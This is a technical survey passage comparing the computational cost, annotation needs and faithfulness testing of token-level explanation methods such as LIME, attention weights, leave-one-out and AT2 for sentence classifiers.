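Thorne and colleagues timed several methods on one processor thread, using their small LSTM classifier for sentence pairs. One of them, Anchors, searches for a set of words that keeps the label the same when other words change. The last column is calculated from their times.

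| Method | Seconds per pair | Time for a million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 64 | 2 years |
| Anchors | 10 | 116 days |
| Tagger trained on token labels | 0.02 | 6 hours |
| Attention with a threshold | 0.01 | 3 hours |

LIME took 6,400 times as long as attention, almost entirely because it runs the model many more times. Thorne and colleagues ran LIME separately on each sentence of a pair, for a total of 10,000 model runs at the default setting. Each run took an average of 6.4 milliseconds, about as long as the single run attention needed.

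Running LIME on fewer altered copies of a text saves time in proportion but makes the scores less reliable. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tested LIME on 1,000 film reviews and found that its explanations became more faithful with more copies.

### What batching and faster hardware change

LIME runs the classifier on many copies of a text, each with some words hidden. Graphics cards can process these copies in batches. Batching suits LIME because the copies don't depend on each other and are nearly equal in length if a mask replaces each hidden word.

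Running a classifier once takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. RoBERTa-base has 85 million parameters outside its vocabulary table, so a 25-token sentence takes about 4 billion operations. A data-centre graphics card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would label a million such sentences in 42 seconds. Explaining them with LIME would take 5,000 times as much computation, or about two and a half days, which is practical for many projects.

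Larger models cancel out much of the gain. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports these average times for one film review on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 |
| Saliency (gradients) | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.45 |
| ReAGent, which replaces tokens repeatedly | 17.50 |
| Value zeroing, which blanks out tokens inside the model | 45.20 |

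The table doesn't include LIME. If one run of the classifier takes about as long as the attention method, LIME's 5,000 runs would take 26 minutes per review without batching.

*Less is More* (2025), which presents another method based on repeated queries, points out that batching can shorten the wait on local hardware without reducing the number of runs that the provider of a hosted model charges for.

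*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in which explaining 50 prompts with 1,000 copies each takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100. At the same price per query, explaining a million texts with 5,000 copies each would cost over $10 million.

### Cheaper ways of hiding words

Leave-one-out hides each word in turn and measures the change in the output, so a 25-word sentence needs 26 runs, including one on the original. This takes fewer runs than LIME but handles redundant evidence worse. If either of two words is enough for the label, leave-one-out scores both zero, whereas LIME only lowers their scores.

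Even leave-one-out takes a lot of computation on long inputs. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made it more than 300 times faster on language models with about 70 billion parameters by storing intermediate results for the unchanged beginning of the text, testing whole paragraphs before single sentences, and using a smaller model from the same family as a stand-in. Storing intermediate results halves the computation without changing the scores, but it works only for models that process text from left to right. It doesn't work for RoBERTa, where hiding a word also changes the vectors of the words before it.

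Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of runs needn't grow with the length of the text. If the model's output is "stable", meaning roughly that complicated interactions between tokens have little effect, their algorithm estimates all leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ with a number of runs of order

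$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. They also proved that no algorithm of this type can do fundamentally better. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is about 215, up to a constant, so the method saves nothing on single sentences and begins to pay off at several hundred tokens. It also needs gradients, which most hosted models don't provide.

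Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, score the sentences of a document by their effect on a language model's answer. After each run, their method updates its estimate of every sentence's contribution and uses these estimates to choose which sentences to keep in the next copy of the document. They report up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods for the same quality. On two question-answering datasets, 40 runs often did better than 60 runs of SHAP, although the differences were tiny on one of them. The 40 runs must happen one after another because each copy depends on earlier results, so 60 runs in one batch might well finish sooner on a local graphics card.

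*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits decision trees to the model's outputs instead of a linear model, so it can detect combinations of words that LIME's scores can't show. For a text with 100 words or other features, an earlier method, SPEX, needs about 20,000 runs of the model, and ProxySPEX reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth as many. Most of the paper's tests used between two and eight times $n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ features. By that formula, a 25-word sentence would need 230 to 930 runs, fewer than LIME's default, and a 512-word review would need 9,000 to 37,000. The shortest inputs tested had 60 features, so it is uncertain how well the method works on single sentences.

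**Using fluent copies.** The version of LIME by Mihaila and colleagues needs only 20 runs of the classifier, but a language model has to write the fluent copies of the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 150 explanations took 150 calls and 58 minutes, or 23 seconds each. LLiMe, an earlier method that paraphrases the text freely, took 3,550 calls and 11 hours. For a classifier as small as BERT-base, writing the copies takes far more computation than running the classifier on them. Each explanation used about 840 input tokens and 1,800 output tokens. At the GPT-4o prices in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, this costs about 2 cents per sentence, or $20,000 for a million sentences.

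Liu, Yu and colleagues run LIME on a small, cheap model and use the result to explain a large, expensive one. They first compare the two models' explanations on up to 50 examples, and accept the small model only if its explanations are at least 90% as faithful to the large model as the large model's own. They then use the small model only for inputs on which both models give the same answer. For GPT-4o, this made LIME about 9 times cheaper on film reviews but only 3 times cheaper on exam questions, presumably because the models disagree more often on exam questions and LIME must then be run on GPT-4o itself.

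*RoPE-LIME* queries the large model only once, to get the text that needs explaining. In its test on single words, a smaller open model then ran 60 times per explanation. The method doesn't check whether the two models rely on the same words.

### When one-off training pays off

AT2, which learns a coefficient for each attention head, takes a lot of computation to train but very little for each explanation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used about 64,000 model runs to train it. Each explanation then takes less than half as long as one model run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

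The alternative is to fit a new linear model to every text, which takes at least 32 runs for similar quality. AT2 becomes cheaper after $n$ explanations, where

$$64{,}000 + 0.5n = 32n$$

This gives $n \approx 2{,}000$. AT2 breaks even after about 250 explanations against a linear model with 256 ablations, and after 13 against LIME with 5,000 copies. For a million explanations, AT2 needs the equivalent of at most 564,000 runs, compared with 32 million for the linear models with 32 ablations.

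The coefficients apply to only one model, so a new version of the model needs another 64,000 runs. A company that replaces its model every month and explains only a few hundred outputs in that time would need fewer runs with the 32 ablations.

The soft attention layer requires training the whole classifier. In the 2021 study by Bujel and colleagues, one training run took about an hour on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Anyone already planning to train a classifier can add the layer with almost no extra computation.

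Training another classifier takes little computation compared with LIME, even for someone who already has one. The hedging data has about 13,100 training sentences after setting aside a tenth for development, and the classifier goes through them 20 times. Each pass over a sentence takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs, because training also computes gradients. The total equals about 785,000 runs, which LIME would use on 157 sentences. For BEA 2019, training takes as much computation as LIME would use on 371 sentences. Trying four values of β would multiply these numbers by four.

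In the 2023 study by Bujel and colleagues, one training pass through the film reviews took about 600 seconds with Longformer and 435 with the sentence-by-sentence model. At that rate, twenty passes would take 3.3 and 2.4 hours. On the BEA 2019 essays, the sentence-by-sentence model was 60% faster.

### How many token labels each method needs

The attention-head method needs token labels to pick the best head and to set its threshold. LIME needs them only to set its threshold, and weighted soft attention needs none with its default settings.

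For both the attention heads and LIME, Bujel and colleagues used all the token labels in the development sets, which contain about 1,450 sentences for CoNLL 2010 and 3,430 for BEA 2019. If an annotator needs 30 seconds per sentence, labeling takes about 12 hours for CoNLL 2010 and 29 hours for BEA 2019, or twice that if two people label every sentence.

A smaller sample can be enough. At the same speed, 250 sentences would take one annotator about two hours.

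Tuning also uses computation. One run per development sentence gives the scores of all 144 heads, but LIME requires 5,000 runs per sentence. Setting LIME's threshold for CoNLL 2010 therefore takes 7.3 million runs, about nine times the computation used to train the classifier.

Language models can mark tokens more cheaply than people, but their quality varies. Mihaila and colleagues compared three models' marks with human marks on 30 ungrammatical sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.81, Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.63 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.37. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had used the same kind of small sample to choose among seven prompts. All three models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Mihaila and colleagues stopped at about 6,000 film review sentences because of the cost of queries.

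These label counts cover only each method's setup. Measuring how well the highlighted words match human judgement on a new task also requires a labelled test sample, whichever method is used.

### What access each method needs

LIME works with any classifier that returns a probability, including one accessed through a commercial API. Explaining generated text is harder because methods such as the one by Pan and colleagues need each token's probability, which not every provider reveals.

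Attention heads and AT2 require access to the model's internal weights, which rules out most hosted models. Training AT2 also requires blocking attention to chosen tokens. The soft attention layer requires the most: the model's weights, the right to retrain the model, and thousands of labelled sentences. An attention probe also requires labelled texts, but not the right to retrain the model.

The table compares the computation and annotation each method needs for sentences of 25 words. "Extra runs" are runs beyond the one that labels each sentence. They include one-off training but not threshold tuning. The figures for AT2 and the linear model come from experiments on language models, so they are only a guide for sentence classifiers.

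| Method | Extra runs per sentence | One-off training | Extra runs for a million sentences | Token labels needed for | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5,000 | none | 5 billion | threshold | output probabilities |
| Linear model with 32 ablations | 32 | none | 32 million | threshold | output probabilities |
| Leave-one-out | 25 | none | 25 million | threshold | output probabilities |
| Best attention head | 0 | none | 0 | choice of head, threshold | attention weights |
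| AT2 | under 0.5 | 64,000 runs | under 0.6 million | threshold | internal weights |
| Weighted soft attention | 0 | equivalent to 0.8–1.9 million runs | 0.8–1.9 million | nothing, with default settings | right to retrain, labelled sentences |

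## Testing whether the highlighted tokens drove the decision

A high MAP shows that a method ranks the annotators' words near the top, but not that the classifier used them. On hedges, even a word count, which involves no classifier, beat LIME. Token labelling measures what a model learns and where it focuses, as Rei and Søgaard say it does, only if the classifier relies on the highlighted words. Checking that requires a separate test.

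*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) shows that attention weights can look sensible to people without identifying the word that most influenced the decision. People compared the attention weights of two sentiment classifiers, one of which was trained directly on where to attend. They judged the trained weights sensible 93.3% of the time and the others 87.9%, and preferred the trained weights almost twice as often. But when words were ranked by the trained weights, the most influential one came 17th on average, lower than in a random order.

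### Deletion tests

The obvious way to test influence is to delete the highlighted words and run the classifier again. DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard measures in 2020, and *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) still uses them. Let $x$ be the sentence, $r$ the highlighted words and $p(\hat y\mid x)$ the probability of the label that the classifier predicts for the whole sentence:

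$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept. If those words drove the decision, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Suppose a classifier gives the Th17 sentence a 0.95 probability of being uncertain. If removing "may" and "seems" lowers this to 0.15, comprehensiveness is 0.80. If keeping only those two words gives 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05.

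Both measures depend on how many words one highlights, and they ignore differences between the scores of those words. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) instead erases parts of every word's input vector according to the word's score. The higher the score, the more its version of comprehensiveness erases and the more its version of sufficiency keeps. This takes the whole ranking into account, but the scale of the scores then matters. Without rescaling, plain soft attention, which gives almost every word 0.99, would do very well on both versions, because the first would erase nearly the whole sentence and the second would keep nearly all of it.

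### Where deletion tests go wrong

Bastings and Filippova (2020) warn in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the probability may fall because the damaged sentence is unlike the training data, rather than because an important word is missing. With grammatical errors, the probability may also not fall when it should, because the gap left by a deleted misspelling can look like another error. The same can happen with LIME. Deleting the same number of random words is a useful comparison because it does similar damage to the sentence.

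Redundant evidence also distorts the results. If either "may" or "seems" is enough for the label, a method that highlights only "may" scores zero on comprehensiveness but perfectly on sufficiency, which is a good reason to report both. Mihaila adds that other pathways in the network may preserve the prediction after an important word is removed.

When the classifier labels a sentence certain because it contains no hedge, deleting any of its words will normally leave the label unchanged. Comprehensiveness is then near zero for every method, so a test on hedges should use only sentences that the classifier labels uncertain.

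Deletion tests favour methods that use deletion themselves. Bastings and Filippova note that researchers remove words both to score them and to evaluate other methods' scores. This gives LIME and SHAP an advantage over attention, but not a decisive one. In masking tests by Eggen and colleagues, gradient-weighted attention beat SHAP on two of three datasets.

Mihaila concludes from these flaws that agreement with human marks is the more principled measure for high-stakes uses. But such agreement can't show when a classifier relies on the wrong words, so an imperfect test of influence is still worth using for that purpose.

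The choice of deletion test can decide which method looks more faithful. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the units of each layer in turn, working backwards until every word has a share. A variant called AttnLRP does better than another, CP-LRP, on measures based on inserting and deleting parts of the input, but CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out on BERT classifiers for film reviews.

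You et al. also give an example in which deletion is clearly the more dependable measure. A network multiplies the inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and AttnLRP's rule splits the output equally at each multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three inputs get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases.

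### Attention compared with other measures of influence

Jain and Wallace (2019) began the debate over attention with *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their experiments used an LSTM followed by a single attention layer, which computes the label from a weighted sum of the word vectors. They argued that weights that explain the label should agree with other measures of a word's influence.

They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They also tested a simpler network in which a word's vector contains no information about the other words. The table gives the average correlations for four datasets, with a range where the two classes differ.

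| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No mixing: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

The attention weights agree only weakly with the other measures in the LSTM, but much more closely in the network that doesn't mix information between words. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the weak agreement, because it assigns each weight to a single word but computes that weight from a vector that any word in the text may have influenced.

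Jain and Wallace (2019) acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, and that many irrelevant words in a text could lower Kendall's tau. But gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention, and irrelevant words should have lowered that agreement too. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found this part of the argument convincing in their critical reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*.

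### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace also argued that if attention explains the label, different weights should produce a different output. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found that the output often barely changed, even when one word originally had a large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and the weights they found were often almost completely different.

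In one negative film review, the original attention weights emphasised "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the alternative weights emphasised "was". The output was 0.01 with either set of weights. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicate the disease. When the classifier predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output.

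Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the network would not necessarily produce these alternative weights. The network computes its weights with parameters trained alongside the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text. An average film review has 179 weights but only one output, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give much the same output. They add that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

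To make the test stricter, they trained a complete second network, the adversary, to imitate the first network's outputs while using different attention weights. The adversary succeeded, although its weights usually couldn't differ as much as those in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the output. On IMDb, one adversary's outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. The average distance between their attention weights, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, was 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69.

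They also tested whether the weights are useful elsewhere. They gave them to a simple network that processes each word without its context, and made it use them to combine the words. The table compares the F1 for the text labels:

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
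| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself, while the adversary's weights made it much worse on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter. This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but a word can help a different network predict the label without having influenced the LSTM.

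The first two rows show how much the LSTM depends on its learned attention weights. Replacing them with equal weights lowered F1 by less than a point on SST and on two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter left the news datasets out of the later tests, arguing that attention can't explain a decision if the classifier doesn't need it. Some of Jain and Wallace's results may simply reflect tasks on which the weights hardly matter.

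### Removing weights inside the network

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) uses an easier test. It checks only whether the attention weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. Serrano and Smith set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and recomputed the label. The text stays intact, so the earlier layers never process an unnatural sentence.

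Removing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often small. In networks whose last attention layer weights whole sentences, neither removal changed the label for 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset.

Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in order of attention weight, highest first, until the label changed. They repeated this with the vectors ranked by each attention weight's gradient. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. In every network that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

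Many labels changed only after most of the vectors had been removed. Far fewer removals were needed in networks whose word vectors contained information from just two neighbours on each side, and fewer still in networks that did not mix information between words. Without mixing, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern with a different test, which makes mixing a likely reason for attention's poor results.

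### Gradients as an alternative

Bastings and Filippova ask why a developer who wants to know which input words led to a prediction would use attention when other methods exist for exactly that purpose. They argue that much of this debate overlooks this simpler question. Gradients take into account the whole path from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one step on that path, after earlier layers may have mixed information from different words. Computing gradients takes only one backward pass, so saving computation is not much of a reason to use attention instead.

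The plain gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector instead estimates saliency, or how much the word contributes to the current output. A classifier can be sensitive to a position even if the word there contributes little.

Their position paper reports no new experiments, and they concede that some gradient methods are also unreliable. They accept attention for other purposes, citing a study in which attention trained on human marks helped people finish a task faster.

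Most of the experiments in this debate used LSTMs, but work on transformers supports the same caution, including Eggen and colleagues' masking tests on BERT. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the models were most likely to use the word, their attention was almost the same whether or not they followed the instruction. The words "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention either way, and the forbidden word received 1.2% when the model followed the instruction and 1.1% when it failed. These figures are averages over many heads, so they could hide a single head that behaved differently.

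### How LIME scores relate to attention

Lopardo and colleagues also derived a formula that links LIME to attention in their one-layer classifier, which computes the output directly from what the classification token reads. With one head, the LIME score of word $j$ is approximately proportional to

$$\alpha_j\,(w^\top v_j)-\alpha_j^{\text{mask}}\,(w^\top v_j^{\text{mask}})$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention the word receives, $v_j$ is its value vector and $w$ contains the weights of the final layer, so $w^\top v_j$ is the value's effect on the output. The second term is the same quantity for the mask token in the word's place. With several heads, LIME's score is this difference averaged over the heads.

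The table ignores the mask term and uses invented numbers for a sentence of three words:

| Word | Attention | Effect of its value | Attention × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |

Attention ranks A far above B, but LIME ranks B above A. LIME's ranking correctly reflects their effect on the output, because A contributes nothing to the output however much attention A receives. LIME also gives C a negative score because C counts against the label, while C's attention weight could be mistaken for moderate support.

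Lopardo and colleagues give the constant of proportionality as 3/2. It should probably be 1, though this doesn't affect the ranking. Under their assumptions, the output is almost a plain sum of one contribution per word, and a least-squares fit to such a sum recovers the contributions themselves. They appear to have overlooked in their proof that copies that keep a given word tend to have fewer hidden words.

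The formula is an approximation for long texts in which no word occurs twice. It also assumes that the classifier attends to padding after the text that is longer than the text itself, whereas most transformers ignore padding. In the experiments, it matched LIME's actual scores well on a review of 99 tokens, some of them repeated.

The restriction to one layer is more serious, because in a deeper network the value vector at the position of "may" also contains information about other words. Attention times effect then measures the contribution of that position, whereas LIME hides the word itself, so the two may disagree.

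### What soft attention weights can show

The weights of the soft attention layer affect the decision more directly than those of a single attention head. The classifier computes the label only from the weighted sum of the token vectors, so a vector with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, and information can bypass any one of them through the others.

Soft attention weights apply to token vectors, and RoBERTa's 12 layers have already mixed information from other words into each vector. In the Th17 sentence, weighted soft attention gave "not" a score of 0.94, although it isn't a hedge cue. The vector at "not" may have picked up information from "may", the word before it. If so, deleting "not" would hardly change the label, while deleting "may" could affect both vectors. A word with a low score can also still matter, because its information may reach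 the label through another token's vector.

A high weight doesn't guarantee influence either. Suppose one removes token $i$ from the layer and rescales the other weights to sum to one, as Serrano and Smith did. The sentence vector then changes from $c$ to $c'$, where

$$c'-c=\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(c-h_i)$$

Removing a token changes little if its vector $h_i$ is close to the sentence vector. For example, if "may" and "seems" each have a weight of 0.5 and identical vectors, removing either one changes nothing, although together they determine the label.

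Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights also raises doubts about whether the highlighted tokens drove the decision. Plain soft attention classified sentences almost as well as weighted soft attention, although it gave nearly every word in a hedged sentence the same weight. RoBERTa can therefore classify these sentences well without concentrating on particular words. A network trained with sharp weights may still have learned to depend on them.

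The two extra losses are another reason for caution, because they affect the scores whether or not the scores reflect how the network uses the words. Bastings and Filippova cite an extreme case, a 2020 paper on deceptive attention in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. The soft attention layer's losses don't have this aim, but the example shows that training can make a word's attention score differ from its influence on the decision.

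Nobody appears to have published a deletion test of the sigmoid-based layer on RoBERTa. Bujel and colleagues measured only plausibility and call how to evaluate faithfulness an open question. The closest evidence comes from Serrano and Smith, who tested networks with a single trained attention layer over all the words of a document. When the encoder mixed information across the whole text, removing a large share of the words' vectors often left the label unchanged. Those networks used softmax weights, no extra losses and much longer texts, so the result may not carry over to single sentences.

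A simple, direct test would be to mask the two highest-scoring words in each sentence the classifier labels positive and record how far the probability falls, then do the same with two random words and with the top two words from LIME and from gradients on the same network. Setting the two highest-scoring tokens' weights to zero inside the layer would show how much mixing between tokens matters. If the label stays the same after this but changes when the words are masked in the input, their information is reaching the label through other tokens' vectors.
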